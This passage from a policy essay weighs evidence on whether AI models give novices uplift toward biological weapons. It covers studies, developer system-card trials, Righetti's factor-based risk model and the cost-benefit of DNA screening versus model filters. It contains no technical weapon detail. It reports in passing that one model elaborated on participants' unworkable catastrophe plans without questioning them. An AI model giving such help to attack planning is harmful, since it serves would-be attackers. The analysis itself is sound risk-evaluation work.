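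According to the study, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, so it slightly overstates the gain in accuracy. Novices with only the internet got about 5% of answers right. Multiplying their odds, 5 right for every 95 wrong, by 4.16 gives about 18% right, which is about three and a half times the accuracy of the internet-only group.

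Models helped novices on seven of the eight sets. On the VCT, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for virologists. Experts had also taken four of the sets. Novices with models outscored them on three, but scored 25.3% to the experts' 32.5% on the fourth, which covered molecular biology. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so these comparisons may be a little unfair to them.

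The exception among the eight was a long virology task on which novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without. All participants had the published paper that the task drew on. The researchers suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage, because participants no longer had to find the right source. The evidence for this is weak, since the researchers accidentally left out part of the task's instructions and models sometimes refused to help.

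The ten people who answered the written questions are also a small sample. Each answered many questions, so the study is better evidence of how models affect scores on those questions than of how much novices differ from one another. Some participants had experience testing language models, which most beginners in biology don't have.

### When the model does better alone

On most question sets, the models scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology set, the models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices who used them. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. The researchers think working back and forth with a model helps on questions like these. But a few participants found some of the questions posted online, and the team stopped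 collecting data on that set early, so web searches may explain part of this result.

People who worry about uplift take the finding to mean that novices held the models back. About 83% of participants tried to check what models told them, and those who deferred more tended to score higher, so a novice could improve just by copying the model's answer. On this view, the measured uplift is an underestimate, and uplift should grow as people learn to trust models or hand more of the work to them, even if the models don't improve.

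A sceptic can say that if people score higher on a test by leaving the answers to the model, the test measures the model and can't show what people are able to do. In a laboratory, a person has to do the work, and they have to notice that something has gone wrong before they can ask the model about it. Copying answers is also risky, because novices with models in the study were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% confident. A mistake that would lose one mark on a test can delay an experiment by weeks.

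Both readings seem right about different things. Novices could probably have got more out of the models, so the study probably underestimates uplift on written questions. The dispute is over whether it also underestimates uplift in a laboratory, and giving novices more practice at written questions wouldn't settle that.

### Developers' own trials

AI companies run their own tests before they release a model and describe these tests in a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's system cards from 2026 include several trials in which people wrote plans, each with a time limit of about 16 hours.

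| Model | Task | Participants | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Protocol for making a difficult virus | 12 with the model, 10 with the older Opus 4.6, 6 with only the internet | Not named |
| Mythos Preview | Plan for a biological catastrophe | 10, all with the model | Outside experts |
| Mythos 5 | Plan for a biological catastrophe | 5 teams of three, all with the model | Outside experts |
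| Mythos 5 | Defence against a crop disease | 6 biologists, each paired with an AI specialist | Independent experts |
| Mythos 5.1 | Defence against a crop disease | 5 biologists, each paired with an AI specialist | Independent experts |

The protocol trial is the only one of these with an internet-only group. Anthropic recruited biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defence. It scored their protocols on a 96-point scale and checked 18 points for critical errors, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. The group with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical errors. The group with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 and wrote significantly better protocols than the internet group. Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best had two critical errors. Working alone, the model averaged 4.0, so here too the human added little.

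Either side can cite these numbers, because a score rises gradually while success depends on getting everything right. Suppose the 18 points are equally hard and errors are independent. Someone who averages 4.3 errors then has a 76% chance of getting each point right (1 − 4.3 ÷ 18) and about a 0.7% chance of getting all 18 right (0.76¹⁸).

| Average critical errors | Chance of a protocol with none |
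|---|---|
| 6.6 (with Opus 4.6) | 0.03% |
| 4.3 (with Mythos Preview) | 0.7% |
| 1.8 (the level Anthropic would consider notable) | 15% |

A sceptic can point out that 0.7% is almost nothing, while a worried reader can reply that it is 27 times the earlier model's figure and that another improvement of about the same size would bring it to 15%. The calculation is rough. The true chances would be lower if some points are much harder than others, and higher if errors tend to occur together. People in a real laboratory could also find and correct an error, which a written protocol doesn't allow for. Anthropic stresses that there would still be a large gap between writing even a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

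In the catastrophe trials, graders of the ten Mythos Preview plans found none that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They also noticed that the model would elaborate on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. But every participant had the model, so the trial couldn't show how much worse the plans would have been without it.

### The newest results

The strongest sign of uplift in these cards came from a defensive task. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that six two-person teams had used Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. Two of the general teams beat all three specialist teams. The graders estimated the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

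Anthropic took this as a sign that the model could replace specialist knowledge on at least some tasks. The sign is weak because there were so few teams. If specialists and generalists were equally good, generalists would take the top two places 20% of the time by chance. There were also no teams without the model, so perhaps the specialists' advantage on this task was small even without it. When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with Mythos 5.1, a slightly more capable model, the specialists did marginally better, although graders couldn't reliably tell which plans specialists had written.

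Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, also from September, reports that the model's abilities in biology differ only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes similar results for Mythos 5.2, the newest model. In two further exercises, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths, 27 of 32 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders thought the work would otherwise have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no plan has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The feasibility scores are probably the most useful of these numbers, because participants without training in the subject can hardly know what they would have managed alone, and graders' estimates of time saved are guesses.

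Anthropic uses such results to decide whether a model has crossed either of two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons. Anthropic treats its recent models as if they had crossed it, but admits that it is hard to be sure. A model crosses the higher one if it could replace the few world-class specialists needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was near this threshold but hadn't crossed it. It discounted the model's impressive results because AI models tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and because getting the best from them still takes a lot of expertise. It also admitted that it couldn't check whether the model's biological designs would work.

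Sceptics have made the same points for years. It is a little odd that Anthropic relies on them at the higher threshold but not at the lower one, where the user is a beginner and would presumably find it even harder to get the best from a model. Anthropic is probably being cautious, because it wants to avoid missing a danger at the lower threshold, and it added extra biology safeguards to Mythos 5 anyway. But Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, about a version of the same model, is less careful. It states without qualification that the company's assessments show the model could give a malicious actor significant uplift. The published trials fit the more hesitant wording better.

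The public record of OpenAI's trials is less detailed. According to Notebookcheck, the company rated GPT-6 Astra "High" for biological and chemical risk, which is below its top level.

### What critics say

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined eight AI companies' tests for biological risk in June 2025. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) found that four companies had apparently published nothing about such tests. Among the others, a large share of the tests were question sets with fixed answers, and models had already reached the top of the scale on most of the public ones.

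The remaining tests were hard to interpret because companies gave few details. In a trial of Claude Opus 4, for example, Anthropic said that a fivefold improvement over the internet group would signal significant extra risk. The internet group had scored 25%, and five times that is 125%. This might make sense if scores could exceed 100%, but the company hadn't published the scale. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy prevents the spread of dangerous information, but they doubt that this explains all the missing details, since nobody could build a weapon from the maximum score on a test. Companies also have a reason to test lightly, because a worrying result would bring extra work and restrictions.

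Peppin and colleagues had found similar gaps in earlier trials. When Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3, it gave neither the number of participants nor their expertise. RAND and OpenAI used the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, so their results were less independent than they looked. Most importantly, Peppin and colleagues knew of no study that linked better access to information to success at any later step. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and materials to make a dangerous virus. If that is right, almost everyone who might receive a better plan would be unable to carry it out.

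Some of this criticism is out of date, since the 2026 cards give group sizes, time limits and the number of possible critical errors. But the internet group in the protocol trial had only six people, which is a very small baseline. In the same card, Anthropic says it measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, which is a different comparison from the one in the trial. Readers still can't see what the graders were looking for.

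The trials also depend heavily on a few people's opinions. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably hadn't reached the higher threshold, but points out that the decision may have relied on fewer than ten experts, including three chemists. One chemist rated the model as no better than a textbook, while the other two rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. Anthropic also hadn't reported any outside assessment of the biological and chemical risks, though it had arranged outside testing for other risks. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* says the tests for the higher threshold have drifted into "what are largely vibe checks" because models keep passing the formal ones.

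### The case for acting on desk results

In reply to the most sceptical position, Ho and Berg argue that a test can be useful even if passing it proves little. A model that can't answer basic questions about virology is unlikely to help anyone make a virus, so a low score is good evidence of safety even though a high score is ambiguous.

Failing such a test can be much stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose 95% of dangerous models and half of harmless ones would pass. By Bayes' rule, someone who initially sees a 20% chance that a model is dangerous should lower that to about 2% if it fails, which settles the question for most purposes. If the model passes, they should raise it only to 32%, which leaves the question open.

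This defence worked well for the models of 2023. It works less well now because nearly every leading model passes, and a test that all models pass can't reassure anyone about any of them. For example, Anthropic considers a VCT score notable if it reaches the expert average of 22.1%, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. Anthropic also plans to drop one of its automated tests, on designing DNA. It says it increasingly doubts the test because the scoring may accept designs that wouldn't work and reject some that would.

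The other argument is that laboratory trials take too long. The results of the 2025 trial came out only in 2026, after developers had released newer models. A company that waited for laboratory proof of danger before adding safeguards would have released the model, and probably its successor, long before the proof arrived. OpenAI applied its "High" safeguards to ChatGPT Agent without definitive evidence of danger, according to the company's *ChatGPT agent*. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely right to take similar precautions with Claude Opus 4, even though they didn't think the tests were strong evidence that amateurs could make biological weapons.

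A sceptic can accept temporary precautions. But if a company takes precautions whenever it can't rule out danger, and its tests can no longer rule it out, the company will never have a reason to stop. Some result has to count as evidence against danger. A laboratory trial is the obvious candidate, but only if the people who want precautions agree beforehand that a null result would reassure them.

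Mowshowitz has the opposite concern. Each new card shows a modest improvement, and he expects someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that keep models below the higher threshold. He isn't convinced that current tests would detect this in advance.

### Same models, different tasks

The novice study and Active Site's laboratory trial both used leading models from mid-2025, made by the same three companies, so the contrast between desk and laboratory results must come mainly from the tasks or the people rather than the models.

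Active Site's novices received goals without instructions, so their trial included planning as well as lab work. The success rate was 6.6% in the internet group and 5.2% in the group with models. If a three-and-a-half-fold gain in planning had produced an equal gain in final success, the rate in the group with models would have been about 23%.

A sceptic concludes that the gain from AI on written tasks disappears in physical work. Another possible explanation is that whoever wrote the test question had already done part of the novice's job, by noticing the problem and describing it properly. If so, a model that asks good questions might close much of the gap between written and physical tasks, even if novices' manual skills didn't improve.

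Experts who worry mainly about trained biologists also have more reason to trust results from desk-based tests than experts who worry about amateurs. A biologist who has the practical skills and lacks only a plan for an unfamiliar virus is more like the participants in Anthropic's protocol trial than like Active Site's novices.

Even a single observation can be hard to interpret. According to the Mythos Preview card, several of the experts who tested the model told Anthropic that it helped most where they knew least. This could be strong evidence of uplift for beginners, or, as one of the experts pointed out, it might only mean that people can't spot a model's mistakes outside their own field.

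### A test that both sides could accept

The simplest improvement would be to have the same people plan a procedure and then attempt it. Researchers could randomly give some novices a model, have everyone write a plan for a harmless procedure, ask experts to grade the plans, and then let everyone try to carry theirs out. If the model improved both the plans and the lab results, desk tests would deserve more weight as an early warning. If it improved only the plans, companies should stop treating high scores on those tests as a sign of danger to come. The trial should also include trained biologists, since the answer may well differ for them.

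Sceptics would want a trial to have a reasonably large control group with only internet access, and to make participants find their own equipment and materials, at least on paper. Ho and Berg warn that a trial which supplies a laboratory may overestimate uplift by removing an obstacle that attackers would face. They also warn that trials may underestimate uplift because real attackers have more time and determination than paid volunteers. People worried about uplift would therefore want a long trial in which participants use current models with safeguards switched off and get some training in using the models.

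The graders shouldn't know which participants had a model, and both sides should approve the scoring before the trial starts. If parts of the scoring are too dangerous to publish, an outside assessor could inspect them and report whether they are sound. The review of the Mythos 5.1 card recommends giving outsiders this kind of access, and cites a SecureBio report on one of Anthropic's risk reports as an example.

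Parts of such a test already exist. Active Site's 2026 study covers the laboratory half, and Anthropic says it is supporting longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill. The crop-disease exercise could be another starting point. Its plans are meant to protect plants, so researchers could grow some of the plants and see whether the generalists' ideas work as well as the graders thought.

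## At which step between a capable model and an epidemic do estimates part?

Even a test that both sides accepted would measure only what people can do with a model. Working out the chance of an epidemic from that result takes several more estimates, and experts can disagree about any of them. Splitting the risk into factors is one way to find where they disagree. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses the simplest version for terrorism, multiplying how often people attempt an attack, how often they succeed and how much harm follows. Someone who thinks AI makes terrorism more dangerous then has to say which of the three factors it changes.

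In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed two experts who estimated how many Americans have the means to misuse a virus's genetic sequence. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and Michael Montague of the Quantum Biology Institute estimated 40 to 70 people. Montague started with a larger pool, 400,000 to 700,000 people to Sharkey's 100,000. But he thought only one in ten had the specialised knowledge, one laboratory in ten had the right equipment, and one person in a hundred could work unsupervised for long enough. Without that last step, his estimate would have been 4,000 to 7,000, close to Sharkey's. Much of the hundredfold gap comes from disagreement over whether anyone would notice a colleague using the laboratory at night, though the two also disagreed about how hard the science was.

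### Six factors

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) applies the same approach to AI uplift. Luca Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit, wanted to turn the results of tests on AI models into an estimate of deaths. His model covers only "lone wolves", meaning one to five people who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. In his model, they make and release a virus to start an epidemic, which he defines as more than 10,000 deaths within three years.

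He estimates the first four factors separately for three groups: biologists with laboratory doctorates, people with a bachelor's degree in a STEM subject ("graduates" here), and everyone else with enough money to try. He is 90% confident that the true value lies within the range in brackets.

| Factor | Biologists | Graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) |
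| Share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.05% (0.005–0.2%) |
| Share of those who would also succeed outside a trial's ideal conditions | 65% (40–100%) | 26% (10–70%) | 26% (10–70%) |
| People per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) |

The fifth factor is the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic, which Righetti puts at 20% (10–40%). The sixth is the number of deaths if it does, which he puts at 2.5 million (0.1–10 million). In his summary, he labels the third row of the table as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but in his calculations he uses it as the share who succeed.

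Multiplying the central values gives the present risk:

- Biologists: 150,000 × 0.20 × 0.65 = 19,500 capable people. At 0.3 per million, the chance of an attack is 0.59% a year.
- Graduates: 20 million × 0.01 × 0.26 = 52,000 capable people. At 0.03 per million, it is 0.16%.
- Everyone else: 200 million × 0.0005 × 0.26 = 26,000 capable people. At 0.01 per million, it is 0.03%.

Together, these factors give about a 0.77% chance of an attack each year, or one attack every 130 years. A fifth of attacks would cause an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.15%. Righetti gets the same figure from 100,000 simulations that draw each factor from its range, and 90% of his results lie between 0.02% and 1.4%.

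He then supposes that AI models pass two tests. In a laboratory trial, they enable an extra 10% of graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza within three months. In a planning trial, they help graduates write attack plans that a panel of security specialists considers satisfactory. He raises the laboratory success rate to 40% for biologists, 11% for graduates and 1% for everyone else. He also doubles the share of graduates and others who would try, because an easier task may attract more people. In his simulations, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold, to 1.05% a year (0.15–12.75%), because most of the newly capable people belong to the groups least likely to try.

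Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that the danger depends on who AI tools help most. Under the model's central values above, biologists account for about three quarters of the present risk, but a fifth in the AI scenario, where graduates account for three fifths.

### Changing one factor at a time

The next table shows the effect of moving each factor from the bottom of Righetti's range to the top, for all three groups together, while the other factors stay at their central values.

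| Factor | Yearly chance of an epidemic, low end | High end | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 0.05% | 0.39% | 8 |
| Laboratory success | 0.03% | 0.44% | 13 |
| Success outside the laboratory | 0.09% | 0.28% | 3 |
| Share who would try | 0.02% | 1.6% | 100 |
| Chance that a release causes an epidemic | 0.08% | 0.31% | 4 |

The share of people who would try matters far more than any other factor. Two experts could agree on all the others and still differ a hundredfold, with one expecting an epidemic every 60 years and the other every 6,000. The table is a little like a value-of-information analysis, but it leaves out how likely anyone is to learn the answer.

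Estimates of deaths per epidemic also span a hundredfold range, though they affect the expected harm and not the chance of an epidemic. The evidence here is better because natural pandemics are a reasonable guide. Most of the disagreement is about the worst cases. Most of the estimates Righetti compares average between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but the averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million when he excludes epidemics that kill more than 100 million people. In a further scenario, AI also helps attackers find more dangerous viruses, which raises the chance of an epidemic only from 1.05% to 1.3% but raises expected deaths from 14,000 a year to 52,000.

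Changing one factor at a time also shows how much of the sevenfold increase a laboratory trial could justify. If only the graduates' laboratory success rises, from 1% to 11%, the central values give a risk of 0.47%, about three times the present figure. Raising it for the other two groups as well gives 0.68%. The rest of the increase, to about 1.1%, comes from assuming that more people would try. A trial could directly confirm the change for graduates, but someone who accepted its result could still reject the other two changes.

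Factors can matter more together than separately. In Righetti's sensitivity test, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if the share of graduates who would attempt an attack rises to one in a million. With both changes, expected deaths exceed 100,000. This is an extreme case, because one in a million is well above the top of his range, but it explains why people who expect AI both to teach skills and to attract new attackers can be much more worried than people who expect only one of these.

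### What trials can measure

Righetti rates the public evidence as strong for the number of people and the number of deaths, but weak for laboratory success, the share who would try, and the chance that a release causes an epidemic. Of the three weak factors, trials can improve the evidence only for laboratory success.

A trial can measure how often novices succeed without AI as well as how much AI helps them. Active Site's 2025 trial ruled out a gain much above 7 percentage points, so the models it tested probably fell short of Righetti's ten-point threshold. But 6.6% of the novices who had only the internet completed the core tasks, while Righetti's model uses a central value of 1% for graduates without AI. Putting 6.6% into the model would double its estimate of the present risk to about 0.33%. The trial could therefore reassure people about AI while making them more worried about novices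 in general.

That substitution overestimates the novices, because the trial was easier than a real project. Righetti thinks that about two thirds of attackers who put in a month would give up before three months, and that most graduates who succeed today would need at least six months. A model would have to help people quickly to make much difference. A trial that keeps its participants for a fixed period can't show how many would have given up.

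Success outside the laboratory is harder to study, though exercises in which trusted teams test existing defences could help. The chance that a release causes an epidemic is harder still to study, since nobody can safely test it on people. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, both experts and superforecasters split into two clusters over whether any known virus design would spread well enough, a split that a median would have hidden. Righetti gave the answers little weight, partly because some participants had misunderstood the question, and relied heavily on private conversations with experts. He withholds the details as too sensitive, so readers have to take this factor largely on trust.

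### Where the reviewers differed

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed a draft in spring 2025 and gave their own values for each factor. Their medians were mostly close to Righetti's, but they had read his reasoning and seen his estimates first, which weakens the agreement as evidence. Individual answers varied much more, and in several cases one reviewer's 90% range didn't overlap with another's.

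Estimates varied more within each group than between the two groups. Superforecasters gave a range about three times as high as Righetti's for the share of graduates who would try. Both groups thought that the chance of causing an epidemic should depend on who made the virus, whereas Righetti had used 20% for everyone. Four reviewers argued that technical education makes people less likely to become violent extremists, and two argued that it makes them more likely.

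Estimates differed more in the AI scenario. All the reviewers assumed the same trial results, yet the median specialist thought the number of capable people would rise from 75,000 to 350,000, a less than fivefold increase compared with Righetti's elevenfold. The specialists' median risk estimate tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%. One reviewer pointed out that cost and access to materials would still hold people back. So even after a successful trial, these experts would probably still disagree about how much novices could repeat on their own after succeeding in a supplied laboratory.

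### How many people would try

The number of would-be attackers is the crux that trials can't measure. Righetti counts someone as trying if they spend at least a month in a given year working towards a virus they mean to use as a weapon. His central estimate is that about one in 33 million graduates does this, so no trial could recruit enough people to expect to include one, and anyone it did include would have good reason to lie about their intentions.

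The historical record is a poor guide to how often people make such attempts. Righetti's rate of 0.03 attempts per million graduates a year means 0.6 attempts a year among 20 million graduates, or 18 every 30 years. As he reads it, the public record contains about two comparable cases in 30 years. He expects many attempts to go unrecorded, and some experts told him that more than 30 times as many Americans intend to use the poison ricin as public cases suggest. His rate fits the record if about one attempt in nine becomes public. Someone who thinks the record is nearly complete should use a rate about nine times lower.

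The two could settle this within a decade or so if every attempt came to light, because one expects six attempts in that time and the other fewer than one. Their real disagreement is over how many attempts go unnoticed. Police and intelligence agencies may have some information about this, and Righetti thinks they are more likely than other researchers to narrow the range. But even a complete record would show only how many people tried when the task was hard. One question raised in Transformer is whether a typical American mass shooter would use a biological weapon instead of bullets if given the chance. The practitioners Olvera interviewed would mostly expect not, since nobody can aim or time an epidemic.

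Other comparisons are no more reliable. For plots to assassinate American presidents, Righetti's main table gives 32 per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million, but his appendix gives one per 400 million, or 0.0025 per million. The appendix figure looks right, because 32 plots since the Second World War among an average of 175 million adults comes to about one per 400 million each year. The appendix also ends with an overall best guess of one would-be attacker per billion people, one-thirtieth of the rate for graduates in the main model.

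If one per billion is right for both graduates and everyone else, and AI still doubles it, the central values give a risk of 0.12% at present and 0.28% in the AI scenario. Uplift would then roughly double the risk instead of multiplying it by seven, and about three quarters of the increase would come from biologists. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a similar formula for biological attacks but avoids the problem by giving no value for the number of attacks.

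### Objections to multiplying

Critics of such models worry that multiplying guesses produces a result that looks more precise than it is. A figure like 0.15% looks like a measurement, even though the factor that affects it most is uncertain by a hundredfold. For this reason, *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which assesses a biological AI model, uses the words "likely", "realistic possibility" and "unlikely" instead of numbers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives numbers for nine kinds of cyberattack but advises against basing decisions on the exact values.

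Righetti replies that experts already make these assumptions and that stating them as numbers makes them explicit. He publishes ranges alongside his central values, and an interactive version lets readers enter their own. This is a good answer, and readers can find the mismatch over assassination plots only because he shows his working. Even with the ranges, though, his headline figure of 2,000 expected deaths a year can mislead, because it is the median of his simulations. A few simulations give enormous death tolls, so the average should be higher, at roughly 8,000 or 9,000 if the results have the lopsided shape he assumes for most of the inputs. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention would want the average.

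Multiplying the factors as if they were independent is also a mistake. Anyone who can do the difficult laboratory work is probably unusually capable at everything else, so the later steps should be easier for them than for a typical person. Assigning a modest probability to each of many steps without allowing for this gives an answer that is too low, an error Righetti calls the multiple-stage fallacy. He warned reviewers about it, raised his own estimates of success outside the laboratory to allow for it, and asked reviewers for an overall estimate that could differ from the product of their factors. He didn't formally model how the factors depend on each other, because he wanted to keep the calculation simple. One reviewer couldn't separate success in the laboratory from success outside it and called them "too intertwined".

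The link between ability and intent is probably more important. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes a common worry that few people both want a biological weapon and know how to make one, and that AI could give the skills to those who want one. Righetti allows for differences between his three groups, but within each group he assumes that capable people are as likely to try as the rest. If the people who want to attack are mostly the least capable, his model overstates the present risk and understates how much AI could add.

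A model can also leave out steps or routes. Leaving out a step makes the estimate too high. One reviewer noted, for example, that state programmes had to do a great deal of work to turn a virus they already had into a usable weapon. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that attackers who fail one way can try another, so leaving out a route makes the estimate too low. If two independent ways past an obstacle each work 20% of the time, at least one works 36% of the time, and a model that includes only one understates the chance by nearly half. Righetti accepts that his estimate leaves out states, larger groups and other kinds of weapon, and suggests treating it as a lower bound on the total biological risk. That holds only if he hasn't overestimated the part he did include.

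### One number or six

The alternative is to ask for a single overall probability, as the Forecasting Research Institute did. This is quicker and, by design, leaves nothing out, but it can hide a disagreement completely. Suppose one forecaster expects three serious attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of causing an epidemic, and another expects three attempts a century, each with a 10% chance. Both would put the yearly risk at about 0.3%. If a new model added five percentage points to each attempt's chance of success, the first forecaster's estimate should rise to about 14% and the second's only to 0.45%.

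Asking for a separate estimate of each factor would have exposed this at once, but it has drawbacks. Each extra question adds a chance of error, and one of Righetti's reviewers complained, "I lose track of what I think as I work through". Someone may judge the overall danger well without knowing how to divide it into six parts. Answering in parts can also commit people to the organiser's assumptions about how an attack would happen.

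The two methods gave similar results here. The institute's participants put the risk at 0.3% at baseline and about 2% in the scenario closest to Righetti's, a rise of about sevenfold, as in his estimate. The agreement isn't independent evidence, because he co-wrote that study and used its participants' answers for several of his factors, though he says he hadn't seen their overall figure when he made his own. The remaining difference may be more useful, because when someone's factors multiply to 0.15% and their overall estimate is 0.3%, an organiser can ask what accounts for the other half. Righetti suggests laboratory accidents, which the overall question counted and his model left out.

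## Can experts agree on safeguards while disagreeing about the risk?

A government choosing a safeguard needs to know whether the risk justifies the cost, not whether the yearly risk of an epidemic is 0.15% or 0.3%. Two experts with very different estimates may agree on whether the safeguard is justified. One sceptic in the 2023 collaboration on AI risk held that a 1% risk and a 25% risk call for the same policy response. If that is right, experts could skip much of the argument over probabilities.

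### The safeguard forecasts

In its 2025 study, FRI also asked forecasters how far safeguards would reduce the risk in its influenza scenarios. If half of non-experts could make the virus, safeguards cut the median expert's forecast from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about nine tenths of the increase over the 0.3% baseline. FRI reports that safeguards also brought the forecast close to the baseline if only a tenth could make it. Superforecasters agreed that safeguards could cancel most of the added risk.

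The 0.4% figure assumes two measures together. Major economies would require companies that make synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids to screen their customers and orders, and AI companies would make their models harder to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring their safeguards. FRI lists only these measures in its key findings, but adds in its fuller description that the most advanced models would have to be proprietary, with closed weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. A ban on publishing them is far more contentious than stronger safeguards, so some people who welcome the 0.4% figure might reject the policy it depends on.

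A combined figure also can't show which measure matters more. If the two measures worked independently and equally well, each would cut the risk by about 43%, and either one alone would leave it at about 0.7%. But two experts could both forecast 0.4% and still disagree about which law to pass first, because one attributes nearly all of the reduction to screening and the other to the model safeguards.

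The forecast also reflects more than the effect of the measures themselves. If all the major economies had passed screening laws, their governments would probably also be cooperating and taking biological threats seriously. Some participants may have lowered their forecasts partly for that reason, and a single country that passed the same law wouldn't get the full benefit.

### What the expert meetings agreed on

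Two meetings in 2025 suggest that agreement on safeguards extends beyond FRI's panel. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a June 2025 discussion in Washington among more than 50 experts from universities, industry and government. They included officials from a national commission on biotechnology and staff from two congressional offices.

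The participants disagreed about where the danger lay. Several emphasised that language models give more people access to knowledge and problem-solving. Others worried more about biological design tools, specialised AI systems that could extend what experts can do. Still others doubted that anyone could yet say how much uplift either kind of AI provides. The report concludes that many of the most serious routes to harm "remain speculative".

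Participants nevertheless converged on layered defences, with several safeguards at different points so that one can fail without disaster. The layers were controls on AI models, screening of DNA orders, monitoring for unusual events, and preparation for an outbreak that the other layers miss. Participants considered controls on models necessary but insufficient, and thought the measures governments could most readily act on were mostly outside the models. Some described early detection as "no-regret" because it would help in many emergencies.

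A measure that nobody should regret can still work badly. The report gives the example of BioWatch, an American programme meant to detect the release of biological agents in cities. Naturally occurring microbes often set off false alarms, which damaged trust in the system and complicated the response.

The other meeting took place in Paris, alongside the 2025 AI Action Summit. RAND's European branch and its centre for global risks organised it with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and about 25 experts from government, industry and research attended. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* reports strong support for "if-then" thresholds, under which a specific, measurable event triggers a response agreed in advance. The participants also proposed eight actions, including common international standards, safe testing environments, and "coalitions of the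 willing" that could start without waiting for every country. The summary lists no disagreements, but there is little to disagree about in proposals this general.

### Why some safeguards divide people less

An expert who thinks AI adds nothing to the risk still has a reason to support screening DNA orders, because screening protects against anyone who orders dangerous DNA, whether or not they have used AI. The same expert has no reason to support a filter on a model, which protects only against the help the model would have given.

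Righetti's estimates show how large this difference can be. He put the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic at 0.15% now and at 1.05% if AI models passed his two tests. Suppose filters block all harmful help from models and screening stops half of all attacks. Both assumptions are invented, and the first is optimistic.

| Safeguards | Risk if AI has the effect Righetti describes | Risk if AI adds nothing |
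|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05% | 0.15% |
| Filters only | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Screening only | 0.53% | 0.08% |
| Both | 0.08% | 0.08% |

If only one measure were possible, a worried expert would choose filters and a sceptic would choose screening. Both would accept screening as an addition. This agreement may be why people at the Washington meeting were so positive about measures outside the models.

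The table suggests that perfect filters and any useful screening should bring the risk below the baseline, yet the median expert's forecast in FRI's study stayed slightly above it. Experts probably expected the safeguards to fail sometimes. They may also have assumed in their baseline forecasts that some safeguards would exist anyway, in which case the extra measures would reduce the risk by less.

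### When the size of the risk matters

A safeguard is worth having if the harm it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost:

risk × share of the risk removed × size of the harm > cost

Two people who differ only about the risk will both support a safeguard if it costs less than the lower of their two estimates of the harm it would prevent, and both oppose it if it costs more than the higher. They will disagree if the cost falls in between. If one puts the risk at 1% and the other at 25%, the higher estimate is 25 times the lower. The sceptic's claim is therefore true only of safeguards whose cost falls outside that range.

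The claim is most plausible for human extinction, where the harm is so large that even a 1% chance would justify almost any precaution that didn't create a comparable danger. But 1% was a high estimate among the 2023 sceptics. Their median at the end of the project was 0.12%, so the claim doesn't apply to most of the people whose agreement would be needed.

Estimates of biological risk differ even more. In FRI's later survey, a quarter of the initial forecasts were at or below 0.005% a year and another quarter were at or above 1%. Suppose an outbreak would do $1 trillion of damage and a safeguard would halve the chance of one. At 0.005%, the safeguard prevents an average of $25 million of damage a year, and at 1% it prevents $5 billion. Forecasters at either figure should support it if it costs $10 million a year and oppose it if it costs $10 billion. If it costs $1 billion, they should disagree,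 because each dollar spent prevents $5 of damage on the higher estimate and 2.5 cents on the lower.

Checking customers who order DNA looks fairly cheap. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a cost of £0.95 per order for checking that the buyer of a longer piece of DNA has a legitimate reason to want it. The sceptics' $25 million would pay for about 20 million such checks, although companies would have other costs, such as comparing each order with databases of dangerous sequences.

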